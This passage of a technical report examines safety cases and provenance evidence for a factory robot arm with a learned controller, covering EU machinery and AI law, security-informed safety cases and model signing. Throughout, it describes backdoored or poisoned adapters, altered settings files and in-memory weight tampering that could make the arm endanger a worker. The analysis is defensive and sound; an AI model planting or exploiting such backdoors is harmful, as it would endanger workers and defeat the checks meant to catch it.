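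The objection on behalf of workers is that a rule already in law has been replaced by one the Commission still has to write. EUROGIP acknowledges that the result will depend on what the delegated acts contain and how they adapt the requirements to machines. The Commission must ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, but a general requirement for robustness could satisfy many readers while dropping the explicit mention of poisoned models. For anyone concerned about tampering, that mention is worth looking for when the drafts appear.

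The move itself doesn't delay protection compared with the amended AI Act, whose duties for high-risk AI in products also begin on 2 August 2028. But the same amending regulation postponed those duties by a year. For about the first 18 months that the Machinery Regulation applies, machine manufacturers will have no directly applicable EU rule that mentions data or model poisoning. Until the EU adopts AI standards under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can show conformity using standards written for the AI Act, once those are available.

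This dispute may not matter for the factory arm. Under Article 6 of the AI Act, AI in a product is high-risk only if the AI is a safety component or is itself the product, and the law requires an independent assessment of the product. The amended text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation from the definition of a safety component, but includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. The arm's controller would probably count as a safety component, because a malfunction could injure somebody. But industrial robots are not on the Machinery Regulation's list of machines that need an independent assessment. If the controller has no safety function, the arm's manufacturer can normally assess the arm without an outside body. The AI is then probably not high-risk, in which case neither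 Article 15 nor the delegated acts would apply to it.

The Machinery Regulation defines a safety component more narrowly. The component must be designed or intended to fulfil a safety function, it must be sold independently, and the machine must be able to work without it or with an ordinary part instead. The learned controller does not meet this definition because its purpose is to move castings. An integrator who checks the definition in only one of the two laws could easily reach the wrong answer for the other.

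### The Cyber Resilience Act and the United States

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies more broadly to products with digital elements, including many connected machines. Manufacturers must assess cybersecurity risks and handle vulnerabilities during the product's support period. They must also exercise due diligence on components from other suppliers, including free and open-source software. The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities began on 11 September 2026, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027. The first European standard to support the Act was published on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

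The due diligence rule is probably the closest EU law comes to a supply chain duty for the factory arm. If weights count as software under the Act, the integrator would have to make reasonable checks on the base model and the adapter. The integrator could confirm who published them, find no reported problems and still install a backdoored model. It may also be unable to pass the duty on, since a research group that gives away a model outside any commercial activity generally doesn't have a manufacturer's obligations.

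The United States has no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. OSHA does not certify robots before sale and has no standard specifically for industrial robots. It relies on general workplace rules, including the employer's duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. The American version of ISO 10218, ANSI/A3 R15.06, is voluntary, though a contract can make it binding. An employer would have to protect the worker from a moving arm whatever the cause, but no federal machinery rule specifically requires anyone to protect the adapter from alteration.

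### Whether the adapter is "critical for compliance"

In the EU, if the adapter is software or data critical for the machine's compliance, Section 1.1.9 requires the integrator to identify it and protect it from corruption. Otherwise, the integrator may still have to record changes to the adapter but has no specific duty to prevent them.

An integrator could argue that the adapter is not critical because the scanner and the safety controller keep the worker safe, so the arm would meet the requirements with any adapter, even a hostile one. The argument is reasonable, but it has to hold for every relevant requirement, and the scanner was chosen for only some of them.

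| Requirement | Would the arm still comply with a hostile adapter? |
|---|---|
| The arm stops before it can touch an approaching worker | Yes, if the scanner and safety controller are adequate |
| Nothing can prevent the arm from stopping after a stop command | Yes, if the command doesn't pass through the learned controller |
| No object that the arm holds may fall or fly out | No, unless something else controls when the gripper can open |
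| The arm stays within its defined movement space, if this rule applies | Yes, if the safety controller enforces the limits |
| The arm stays within its defined task, if this rule applies | Probably not, because the safety controller doesn't know the task |

The gripper is the clearest problem because, in this installation, the learned controller decides when to open it. Section 1.2.1 requires particular attention to preventing held objects from falling or being ejected, and an altered adapter could drop or throw a casting without the arm entering a forbidden zone. Unless the integrator adds a separate interlock or a barrier that catches castings, the adapter is critical for compliance with that requirement.

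The adapter can also become critical because of how the integrator wrote the risk assessment. If the assessment assumes that the arm carries castings low over the bench or slows down near the fixture, the integrator is relying on the adapter for safety, even if the adapter has no official safety function.

For this arm, it is better to start by treating the adapter, the base model and the converted file as critical. The integrator may remove that label only after showing, for each requirement, that the machine complies whatever the model does. Stating that the scanner handles safety would not be enough. Labelling every file critical, however, would mean more checks for each update, and staff may stop taking the label seriously if it covers even the display language.

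Even with the label, the integrator only has a duty to protect the adapter as delivered. If the developer or somebody at the hub had already inserted a backdoor, that protection would preserve it. The safety case therefore also needs evidence about the adapter's history before delivery, and an argument about what the arm could do if that evidence is wrong.

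## Security-informed safety cases

A security-informed safety case is one whose claims, arguments and evidence also account for deliberate attacks. In 2013, Netkachova, Bloomfield and Robert Stroud published a method for adding security to an existing safety case. An integrator could use the method to decide where evidence about an adapter's history belongs, and what else in the case has to change if a supplier might be dishonest.

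### The 2013 proposal

The proposal's example is an outline case for a device such as a smart sensor or an infusion pump. The top claim is that the deployed device delivers an acceptable service, which includes being safe. The case first splits this claim by time. The service has to be acceptable now and stay acceptable as components fail and the surroundings change.

For the service to be acceptable now, its users must be properly trained, the device must be configured correctly, and the purchased device must be sound. People usually trust a purchased device because an example of it has been evaluated, so the claim that it is sound needs two subclaims, labelled C41 and C42 in the proposal. C41 is that the evaluated device is acceptable, and C42 is that the supply chain delivers a device equivalent to the evaluated one. To support C41, an engineer argues that the device meets its safety properties,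 that its makers have dealt with vulnerabilities and hazards, and that the design reduces the risks of deployment, for example by making failures obvious. Netkachova and Bloomfield note that C42 can be tricky to support after "small" changes to a digital system.

The next step is to work out how an attacker would affect each claim.

| Claim | What changes once attackers are admitted |
|---|---|
| The service is acceptable | The author states who might attack and with what resources, and adds claims that the device keeps secrets and does not help anyone attack it or other systems |
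| The service stays acceptable | The case covers malicious events, and protections that weaken as attackers improve |
| Configuration and training are adequate | The wording stays, but the detail now includes independent checks, restricted access to configuration tools and security awareness |
| The device meets its safety properties | The properties include security functions, which must not interfere with the safety functions |
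| The makers have dealt with vulnerabilities and hazards | The claim covers every stage of development, every organisation involved, and attacks on the evidence |
| The supply chain delivers an equivalent device (C42) | The wording stays, but the claim needs much more scrutiny |

Attacks on the evidence are the least familiar of these to safety engineers. Safety standards already require developers to justify their trust in tools, but mostly to guard against honest mistakes. An attacker could make a tool insert code or suppress its findings. At the factory, a malicious conversion tool could add a backdoor to the arm's model, and a malicious test script could leave failed picks out of the log. In a later paper on smart devices such as radiation monitors, Netkachova and Bloomfield, with Eoin Butler and Sofia Guerra, recommend an explicit claim that the evidence is trustworthy, split if necessary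 into a claim for each organisation that supplied it.

Alongside the revised case, the 2013 proposal describes an eight-step risk assessment, which the assessors repeat as they learn more:

1. Describe the system, its surroundings and any existing safety case.
2. Identify who or what might threaten it, and how.
3. Refine the models of the system to the level of detail those threats require.
4. Make a preliminary analysis of consequences, vulnerabilities and existing protections.
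5. Work out specific attack scenarios, concentrating on the worst consequences.
6. Match attackers to scenarios and rank the results by risk.
7. Review the defences, check how far the result depends on uncertain judgements, and choose extra protections.
8. Report to the people who have to act on the result.

For the factory arm, the second step might identify a dishonest adapter developer as a threat. The fifth might describe an attack in which the adapter opens the gripper mid-swing when a mug is on the bench. The seventh might add an interlock that keeps the gripper closed except over the bin and the fixture.

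C42 has a limit that matters more for a learned model than for a sensor. If somebody put a backdoor into the base model before anyone evaluated it, the supply chain can deliver an exact copy, and C42 will be true even though C41 is false. The integrator has much less evidence for C41 than for C42.

### A claim tree for the factory arm

The tree below rebuilds the device case for the arm. "Supportable" means the integrator could collect good evidence today with reasonable effort, and "assumed" means it mostly could not.

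**Top claim: the arm is acceptably safe for moving castings at this bench with a worker beside it, including against the attackers named in the case.**

- **The arm is safe as installed**
  - *Tests*
    - The arm made 3,000 independent picks under the listed conditions without a dangerous failure. **Supportable**
    - The test log is complete and nobody has altered it. **Supportable**
    - The controller now on the arm is equivalent to the one that passed the tests. **Supportable**
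  - *Base model*
    - The downloaded base model is equivalent to the one its developer published. **Supportable**
    - The published base model has no hidden dangerous behaviour. **Assumed**
  - *Adapter*
    - The downloaded adapter is equivalent to the one its developer published. **Supportable**
    - The published adapter has no hidden dangerous behaviour, alone or combined with this base model. **Assumed**
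- **The arm stays safe**
  - *Update*
    - Nobody can install a new model or adapter without the integrator's approval. **Supportable**
    - Each new version passes the same tests before it runs beside a worker. **Supportable**
    - No new version brings in hidden dangerous behaviour. **Assumed**
    - If somebody discovers a backdoor in a version already in use, the factory hears of it and stops the arm. **Partly supportable**
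- **Whatever the controller does, independent safety functions prevent harm.** **Partly supportable**

Of the twelve lowest claims, seven are supportable and three are assumed. The assumed claims all concern hidden behaviour that was already there when a model or adapter left its developer. If any of them is false, the argument that relies on the controller fails, even though the seven supportable claims would all still be true. The last branch is separate because only it could protect the worker in that situation.

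The equivalence claims are easier to support if the integrator runs the acceptance tests with the converted file on the arm the factory will use. Netkachova and Bloomfield similarly suggest assessing the smart devices that will go to the plant instead of typical ones. Published benchmark results for the base model support the claims less well, because somebody else produced them with a different file and a different robot.

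*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a framework by Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby, makes this kind of dependence harder to overlook. It limits arguments to five types of step, each with conditions the author has to meet. In a substitution step, the author replaces a claim about one thing, such as the real system, with a claim about another that has better evidence, such as a test system, and has to justify the exchange. In the tree above, each equivalence claim is the justification for a substitution.

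The framework also uses "confirmation measures" to assess how strongly evidence supports a claim. One simple measure divides the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. If an untampered model always passes, clean tests give a ratio of 1/(1 − *d*) for the claim that nobody has tampered with the model, where *d* is again the probability that the tests would expose tampering. The ratio is 100 when *d* is 0.99, about 1.35 when *d* is 0.26, and 1, meaning no support, when the tests never include the trigger.

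The integrator can't tell from such ratios when to stop collecting evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to a case about people misusing AI for cyberattacks, points out that Bloomfield and Rushby give no threshold for sufficient evidence. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby hold that no single measurement captures confidence.

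### Integrity levels and security levels

A reviewer might want to grade each branch. The arm's protective stop already has a grade, PL d or SIL 2, and the access controls on updates could get a security level under IEC 62443. A way to convert one grade into the other would be convenient.

*Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (Braband, 2017) explains why safety integrity levels don't map simply onto security levels. A safety integrity level limits how often a function may fail, whereas a security level describes the attacker that a protection should withstand. IEC 62443 also allows a separate security level, from 0 to 4, for each of seven groups of requirements, such as access control and system integrity, so there are 5⁷, or 78,125, possible combinations.

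A draft part of IEC 62443 tried to derive security levels from risk anyway. The assessor scored likelihood *L* and impact *I* from 1 to 5 and multiplied them to get a risk *R*. With 4 as the tolerable risk, the required level was:

Security level = min(4, ⌊*R*/4 − 1/4⌋)

The half-brackets mean rounding down. A "likely" attack (4) with "minor" impact (2) has a risk of 8 and needs level 1. A "possible" attack (3) with "moderate" impact (3) has a risk of 9 and needs level 2. Braband objects that multiplying the scores is meaningless because they are only ranks. "Moderate" ranks above "minor", but that doesn't make it one and a half times as bad. The draft also gave no reason why a larger risk should call for protection against a more skilled attacker. The draft failed its vote. Braband calls it a fallacy to quantify risk reduction for security as engineers do for safety.

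The two scales do overlap at the low end. Security level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse, which safety engineers have to consider anyway. Braband found that railway safety standards directly cover more than half of the level's 41 system requirements, and that railway safety systems usually meet about another quarter as good practice.

Attackers also undermine the probability calculations behind integrity levels. If two independent protections each fail once in 1,000 demands, both fail together about once in a million demands. That figure no longer applies if an attacker can disable both with one change. BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2018), a British code of practice for connected vehicles better known as PAS 11281, gives the example of a car that suddenly accelerates just as its brakes fail. Engineers might dismiss that combination as too improbable, but an attacker could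 cause it deliberately. BSI concludes that an integrity level chosen with random failures in mind may be too low once attacks are considered.

### Stopping and patching

Safety engineers often design a machine to stop when something goes wrong. Netkachova and Bloomfield warn that this makes denial-of-service attacks relatively easy, since an attacker only has to trigger the stop. Karachristou and Clark, in *Impact of security on safety*, list deliberate triggering of the safety features among the threats to a welding robot. At the factory bench, a backdoored adapter could repeatedly trip the protective stop by swinging the arm towards the worker. Each stop would protect the worker, but after thirty in a shift, somebody may be tempted to shrink the scanner's zones.

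A security measure can also make a system less safe. BSI describes an access system that stays locked when it fails, which keeps intruders out but can trap people inside during a fire.

Patching probably creates the harder conflict for learned controllers. A security engineer wants to replace a compromised file immediately, while a safety engineer first wants to know what the replacement will do. Suppose the adapter's developer announces that somebody altered its training data and publishes a clean version the same day. At one pick a minute, repeating the 3,000 acceptance picks takes 50 hours. Until then, the factory can run the compromised adapter, run the new one without the test evidence, or leave the arm off. Leaving it off is clearly best for this arm, but the choice is harder for an operator whose machine can't simply be stopped.

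Netkachova and Bloomfield acknowledge that safety justification may be too slow for security and call this both an institutional and a technical problem. BSI advises keeping enough staff available to update the safety case so that paperwork doesn't delay patches.

A more ambitious answer is a dynamic safety case, which is revised throughout the machine's life using data from its operation. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) cites a proposal for such cases by Ewen Denney, Ibrahim Habli and Ganesh Pai. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), includes a template for systems that change over time. For the factory arm, a dynamic case could link the claim about test results to the fingerprint of the installed file, and mark the claim as unsupported whenever the file changed.

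This would catch an unapproved update quickly but would do little about a backdoor present from the start. Months of uneventful operation would make the safety case look stronger even though the backdoor was still there. The monitoring data would also become evidence that an attacker might want to falsify.

### One merged case or two linked ones

Safety and security work proceed at different speeds, which is one reason to keep the two cases separate. Netkachova and Bloomfield favour integration, partly because customers don't want to pay twice for assurance or discover late in a project that safety and security requirements conflict. A merged case makes such conflicts visible to everyone, but any change to a security measure may reopen an argument that a safety assessor has already approved.

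Braband wants to keep safety and security requirements and certification as separate as possible, with the safety case referring to the security work where safety depends on it. He still recommended this separation for safety-critical systems in *Safety vs. Security* (2023).

*Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) describes a compromise developed at the University of York, in which safety and security specialists work separately but meet at planned synchronisation points to exchange specified information and settle trade-offs. The example is a welding cell where a robot and an operator hand parts to each other. The researchers expect evidence from suppliers to be difficult to get. For instance, a vendor may release a security fix only as a finished program, which leaves the robot's owner little to examine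 before installing it.

BSI's revised *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2026), published on 7 April, divides the work in a similar way. Its published scope says that security management identifies the threat, the vulnerability and possible mitigations, while safety management assesses the consequences and manages the safety risk. It adds that security work may reveal new hazards, whereas the 2018 edition said that security issues typically don't create any. This change is welcome for machines as versatile as a robot arm.

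IEC TR 63069, a technical report on industrial control systems, separates safety and security more sharply. As Gleirscher and colleagues describe it, engineers first create a security perimeter and then analyse safety inside it. This lets safety engineers use their normal methods, but it makes everything inside depend on the perimeter. In an expert discussion of the report, Matthew Squair asked whether a security function that filters what reaches a safety function would need the same level of assurance as the safety function. Ladkin (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, called the question "another can of worms" and agreed that it would.

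A perimeter is also a poor model for supply chain tampering, because an authorised integrator carries the altered adapter through it. Karachristou and Clark's threat model for the welding robot has a related gap. It lists current employees, former employees, competitors and dissidents as types of attacker, but someone who contributes altered demonstrations to a public dataset might be none of these and may never have heard of the factory.

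For the factory arm, linked safety and security cases seem better than one merged case, because the adapter and the security measures around it will change much more often than the scanner. To make the link specific, both cases should contain the same equivalence claims and the same description of the attacker, and any new model file should trigger a synchronisation point. Otherwise, the safety case will rest on another unsupported assumption, that security has dealt with tampering.

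### Claims without a probability of attack

The most serious objection to the whole approach is that nobody can honestly say how probable an attack is. In principle, the probability of harm is a sum:

*P*(harm) = *P*(no attack) × *P*(harm if there is no attack) + the sum, over every possible attack *k*, of *P*(*k*) × *P*(harm if *k* happens)

Functional safety helps engineers estimate the probability of harm when there is no attack. If they can't estimate *P*(*k*), they can't calculate the total probability of harm or show that the arm meets a numerical target for overall risk.

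Peter Ladkin puts the objection strongly in *The Notion of Security Risk*. Once a means of attack is in place, he argues, harm depends on whether somebody chooses to use it, and engineers have no way to estimate whether that person has just had a row with a lover and wants to break something. He would grade a vulnerability by how few obstacles remain:

1. Nobody knows of the vulnerability.
2. Somebody knows of it, but has no way to exploit it.
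3. A way to exploit it exists.
4. There is also a way to get the exploit into this system.
5. The exploit is installed.

Ordinary software flaws often start at the first level and move up as people discover them. A backdoored adapter is at the third level or higher when its author uploads it, and reaches the fifth when the integrator installs it. The integrator doesn't know about the backdoor, so the scale is more useful for explaining the danger than for grading a particular file.

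Safety engineers already work without some of these numbers, such as those for systematic failures in software, which partly answers the objection. Many top claims, like the insulin pump's, aren't numerical either. But Netkachova and Bloomfield admit that it will be difficult to show that security risks are as low as reasonably practicable.

The other part is to make the claim conditional on a stated threat. BSI suggests engineers might estimate risk for attacks up to a given level of capability, and rely on resilience and incident management for stronger attacks. For the arm, the integrator might claim that even if the adapter commands the worst motions the arm can make, the arm will stop before it touches an approaching worker, provided the attacker cannot alter the scanner or the safety controller. Engineers can test this claim, and can estimate how often the hardware would fail to protect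 the worker, without knowing how likely such an adapter is.

This reply is sound, but it leaves a much weaker claim. The factory's owner gets no overall figure to compare with other risks or with the cost of a fence. An attack outside the stated threat may injure the worker without making the claim false. Somebody also has to choose which threat to state. Netkachova and Bloomfield expect government agencies to advise on this for smart devices, which is plausible for a nuclear plant but less so for a firm that handles castings.

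Existing scales of attacker capability don't fit this kind of tampering well, either. The smart-device paper has five levels. Level A is someone without access to the system, such as an unskilled person running other people's attack programs, and level E is an expert who can build special tools and influence expert insiders. A researcher who poisons a public dataset has an expert's skills but no access to the arm. An integrator who decided that only levels A to C were realistic could exclude this person by accident, even though small academic teams have built working backdoors for robot models. A better scale would describe what the attacker can change, such as "any weight in the adapter, before download".

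A conditional claim can also become empty if its condition excludes the problem. "The arm is safe provided that nobody has altered the adapter" is empty in this way, whereas "the arm is safe even if somebody has altered the adapter" is useful to the owner. Both contain a condition about attackers, so a hurried reader could mistake one for the other. The three assumed claims in the tree are of the first kind.

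### Whether these cases find more problems

None of this work tests whether security-informed safety cases reveal problems that separate safety and security reviews would miss. The 2013 paper calls its example preliminary. The smart-device paper draws on its authors' experience of assessments for government and industry, but reports no such comparison. Gleirscher and colleagues offer their list of challenges as a preliminary research roadmap and found no earlier published research specifically on the security of collaborative robots.

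There is some evidence that the method is gaining acceptance. Stroud (2026), in *PAS 11281*, notes that a proposed guide to interpreting UN Regulation 155, which covers vehicle cybersecurity, lists BSI's code as an option for manufacturers. But acceptance doesn't show that the method works, and the sources that recommend it are not independent of one another, because Bloomfield helped write the 2013 proposal, the smart-device paper, the 2018 edition of BSI's code and Assurance 2.0.

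In *An Example for Safety and Security*, Ladkin doubts that arguing from principles will settle how safety and security should work together, and suggests working through concrete examples. A robot cell would be a good example. Researchers could give several teams the same arm, documents and budget, plant a backdoored adapter and some ordinary faults, and have half the teams write a security-informed case while the others carry out separate safety and security reviews. They would need to count false alarms and hours worked as well as faults found, since a method that flags more problems will usually catch more real ones.

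## What provenance evidence shows about a model and its adapters

Provenance evidence consists of the records, signatures and attestations that show where a model came from, how it was made and whether it has changed. The integrator needs it to support the third premise of the safety case, that the model installed on the factory arm is the one that was assessed. Current tools can support that premise fairly well. They provide much less evidence about whether the model is safe, although people often treat a valid signature as proof of both.

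### Four claims that people confuse

An integrator who reports that a model's provenance "checks out" could mean any of these:

- **Integrity:** the file has not changed since somebody signed it.
- **Origin:** the file came from the named party.
- **Process:** the named party made the file by the stated process from the stated data.
- **Harmlessness:** the model contains no harmful behaviour.

Provenance evidence can correctly establish a model's integrity, origin and process even when the model is harmful. Suppose a contributor alters 20 of the 500 demonstrations for the castings adapter, and the adapter's developer doesn't notice. The developer trains on all 500, publishes an accurate record of the code and data, and signs the result. The integrator's checks all pass because the altered recordings are part of the stated data, but the arm still swings at the worker when the trigger appears.

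Something similar has already happened with ordinary software. In 2020, attackers inserted malicious code into an update while the software company SolarWinds was building it. SolarWinds then signed the update with its genuine certificate, and thousands of customers installed it.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group, covers claims about a model's integrity, its provenance and its other properties, such as a test score. Every claim ends with the words "as attested by identity A". A developer could sign the statement "this model has no backdoor", and the signature would prove only who made the statement. The guide says that signing does not guarantee performance or robustness. It recommends that users stop trusting a signer who is found to have made a false claim, but if the model has a backdoor, nobody may discover that the claim was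 false until the trigger appears.

Provenance checks are still worth making because they guard against some kinds of tampering. Suppose the integrator puts the probability of a tampered adapter at 1%, with 0.4% for tampering on the hub or a mirror site and 0.6% for tampering before the developer signed. A valid signature from the right developer removes almost all of the 0.4% but none of the 0.6%, however often the integrator repeats the check.

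### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed to resist deliberate forgery. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If the download's hash matches the published one, the download is intact, as long as the published hash is genuine.

A signature also identifies the signer. The main format for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation. According to NVIDIA, the publisher lists every file with its hash and signs the list as a whole. The integrator verifies the signature, recomputes the hashes from its own copies of the files and compares them with the list.

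Publishers can sign with a long-lasting key, but a thief who steals it can sign anything. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids this with short-lived certificates. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the steps:

1. The training workflow proves its own identity, or its developer's, to Sigstore's certificate authority through an existing login service.
2. The authority issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model.
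3. The workflow signs the model and enters the signature and certificate in a public log.
4. The developer uploads the model with the certificate and proof of the log entry.
5. A user checks all of these against the identity they expect, even after the certificate has expired.

The log makes it hard for a rogue employee to sign a model secretly in the company's name, but only if somebody at the company reads the log. The integrator also has to know which identity to expect, since an impostor with a similar account name can produce a valid signature. An attacker who controls a mirror site could supply an old signed version with a known flaw, so the integrator should also check the version.

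A signature can only reveal changes made after signing. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them to its own catalogue, so tampering in that interval would go undetected unless another control covers it. OpenSSF recommends signing during training and verifying the signature at each later use. A publisher could reasonably sign both during training and just before publication.

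A signature can reveal tampering only in the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that publishers often sign the weights but not the templates and settings, so an attacker can change those without invalidating the signature. Robot models have a particularly sensitive file among these settings. OpenVLA outputs numbers on a standard scale and uses stored statistics to convert them into physical movements. If the statistics map the range −1 to 1 onto −2 to 2 centimetres, changing those limits to −4 and 4 doubles every movement without changing the weights.

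### Records of how a developer made the model

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a specification for describing how software was built. Google (2023) proposed using it for models because a signature alone does not provide all the information users want. Build level 1 requires a record of the build process. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs the record. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing keys away from the people who write the build steps.

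A developer can treat a training run as a build, with a record that identifies the code, the base model, the datasets and the finished file. At level 3, this record would be hard for a dishonest employee to forge. The employee could still train on altered demonstrations, and the service would correctly record the hash of the altered data.

A bill of materials lists a product's components. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats, both have versions for AI that can list base models and datasets. The integrator has to trust the list's author, who may have left something out or may not know where an earlier supplier got its data.

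Bills of materials are most useful after somebody finds a problem. If a dataset's curator discovers altered recordings, an integrator with complete lists can find every affected arm the same day. Soto Valero (2026), in *Your Model Is a Dependency*, recommends keeping such a list and pinning every component to an exact version, as programmers do for ordinary software.

Attested training gives stronger evidence about the training process. The developer trains inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose hardware signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. The integrator then relies on the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer's word. However, attestation does not detect malicious demonstrations among those inputs.

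Another option is for an independent party to repeat the training and compare the two models, but rounding makes an exact match difficult. In standard computer arithmetic, the order of addition can change the result, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split large sums among many units and may add the parts in a different order each time. The resulting differences can grow over a long training run. The second model will therefore usually be close to the first but not identical, which does not rule out a backdoor.

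### Repeating the conversion

Repeating a conversion takes much less computation than repeating training. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined quantisation, the rounding step in conversion. They found usable files in 198 of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a format for running compressed language models on ordinary computers.

None of the 198 repositories recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the conversion and be sure of getting an identical file. All of them lacked details of the compiler, processor and arithmetic settings, partly because GGUF has no field for this information. Liu and Tsai tried four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, but could not reproduce any of the main compressed files from the published details. After they worked out two missing settings, seven of the eight files they targeted matched exactly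 on one common type of processor. Better records would therefore solve much of the problem.

The converter's signature doesn't show that the conversion was honest, because a dishonest converter can validly sign a backdoored file. The converter is also often not the developer who signed the original weights. Liu and Tsai also tried a statistical test to distinguish tampering from harmless rounding differences, but it missed a targeted edit. Even an exact match doesn't rule out a malicious model, because an honest conversion preserves any malicious behavior in the original.

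The factory arm's integrator does its own conversion, so it can record the tool version, the settings, the type of processor and any sample data that guided the rounding. It can also repeat the conversion on a second computer with a separately obtained copy of the tools. If the two files match, an attacker would have had to compromise both copies of the tools in the same way to alter the result.

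### From the stored file to the running model

In secure boot, the hardware uses a built-in key to verify the first program, which verifies the next one before running it, and so on up to the operating system. Model weights are data, so secure boot usually doesn't verify them unless the program that loads the model also checks them.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a check right after download and another just before loading. Practice lags behind this advice even in data centres. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), which concerns a common system for running software across many servers, reports that large publishers now sign models but that checking the signatures on download is still manual.

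Hardware attestation lets another computer check what a machine has loaded. As each program starts, a security chip updates a running record:

new record = hash(old record, hash of the next program)

A later program can't erase an earlier entry, because each value depends on all the previous ones. The chip signs the final value together with a fresh random number from the checking computer, so nobody can reuse an old response. NVIDIA describes a system that releases a model's decryption key only after such a check. A robot could use the same method, which would leave it unable to decrypt the weights if somebody had changed its software. The integrator would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever drew up the list of approved software.

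These checks end once the model is in memory. Anthropic notes in a paper on protecting models in use that a computer running a model needs direct access to the values of its weights, so other parts of the computer may also have access to them. In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstrated the danger. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes how compromised infrastructure could affect a model without ordinary security controls detecting a problem.

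*Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) lists firmware, memory controllers and management processors among the components that control a model while it runs. *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that researchers altered a model's weights in one example. Eclypsium's report calls the result an "integrity gap" between the verified file and the state that produces the answers. The stored file would still match its hash and have a valid signature.

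The attack requires deep access to the computer, and the demonstration covered general AI infrastructure rather than robots. But a robot's computer also has firmware, drivers and an operating system, which the integrator normally buys from someone else.

Some attacks on a running model need less access. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) describes a flaw in NVIDIA software that let researchers reach Ollama, a program for running models locally, and persistently change a model's behaviour. NVIDIA has fixed the flaw. Checking the model only at download would not have revealed the change.

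| Mechanism | Claim it supports | Whom the integrator has to trust | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published hash | Integrity | Whoever controls the page showing the hash | Changes made before publication |
| Signature | Integrity and origin | The signer and the certificate or login provider | Changes made before signing |
| SLSA record | Process | The build service | Altered data that the record lists accurately |
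| Bill of materials | Process, in part | The author of the list | Anything the author omitted or didn't know |
| Attested training | Process | The chip's manufacturer | Altered data |
| Repeated training or conversion | Process | Whoever repeats it | Altered data, code or source model |
| Secure boot | Integrity of the start-up software | The computer's manufacturer | Altered weights, unless the loader checks them |
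| Attestation at load time | Integrity up to loading | The chip's manufacturer and whoever approves software | Later changes in memory |

None of these mechanisms supports the harmlessness claim. Evidence for that claim has to come from tests, backdoor scans and scrutiny of the data, each of which has limits.

### One base model and ten adapters

Evidence about a base model with one adapter is not direct evidence about the same base with another. Suppose the factory already has an adapter for castings and adds one for handling trays. If the integrator merges both, each adapted weight matrix becomes *W* + *B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂. The two corrections add up within a single multiplication, but the model then passes the result through nonlinear functions, so their combined effect on its output is generally not the sum of their separate effects.

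To see how this can go wrong, suppose one unit in the network outputs max(0, *x* − 1), which stays at zero until its input *x* exceeds 1. When a mug is in view, the castings adapter and the trays adapter each add 0.6 to *x*. Either adapter alone leaves the unit at zero, but together they raise *x* to 1.2 and switch it on. This could happen by accident, or somebody who published both adapters might arrange it deliberately.

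*Position* (2025), a paper on reusing LoRA adapters, mathematically analyses two adapters that have each taught a language model one relation, such as who a person's mother is or where a person was born. In this analysis, adding the adapters does not make the model combine the two relations correctly.

In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) merged four adapters that had passed basic checks into a language model with eight billion weights. The model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 70.7% to 60.3%, and its score on programming problems fell from 62.8% to 44.5%. When they halved the strength of every adapter, the scores rose to 70.5% and 56.1%. The adapter strength is a single number in a settings file, and halving it changed the programming score by nearly 12 percentage points, so a safety case has to record that number along with the adapters.

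With one base model and ten adapters, there are 10 configurations with a single adapter and 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 with a pair. At 50 hours for each set of 3,000 acceptance picks, testing all 55 would take 2,750 hours, or almost 115 days of continuous testing on one arm. Allowing any combination of adapters gives 1,023 configurations. Even if only single adapters and pairs are allowed, two versions of the base model and three levels of quantisation would increase the total from 55 to 330.

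The integrator can avoid most of this work by approving a short list of configurations, testing only those, and preventing the arm from running any others.

| What changes | What to identify and sign | What to reassess |
|---|---|---|
| An adapter | The new file, the exact base version it needs and the record of its data | Every approved configuration that includes it |
| The base model | The new weights and the adapters retrained for them | Every approved configuration |
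| The quantisation | The tool, settings, processor, sample data and resulting file | Every configuration that uses the new file |
| A merge | Each adapter, its strength and the merging method | The merged model, as a new controller |
| Movement statistics or other settings | The changed file | The range of movement, then the acceptance tests |

To tie these records together, the integrator can give each configuration one identifier:

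identifier = hash(base model, adapters, merge settings, conversion settings, other settings, installed file)

Each acceptance-test log should include the identifier, and the arm should check that identifier before loading the model. The same record would help meet the Machinery Regulation's requirement to identify installed software.

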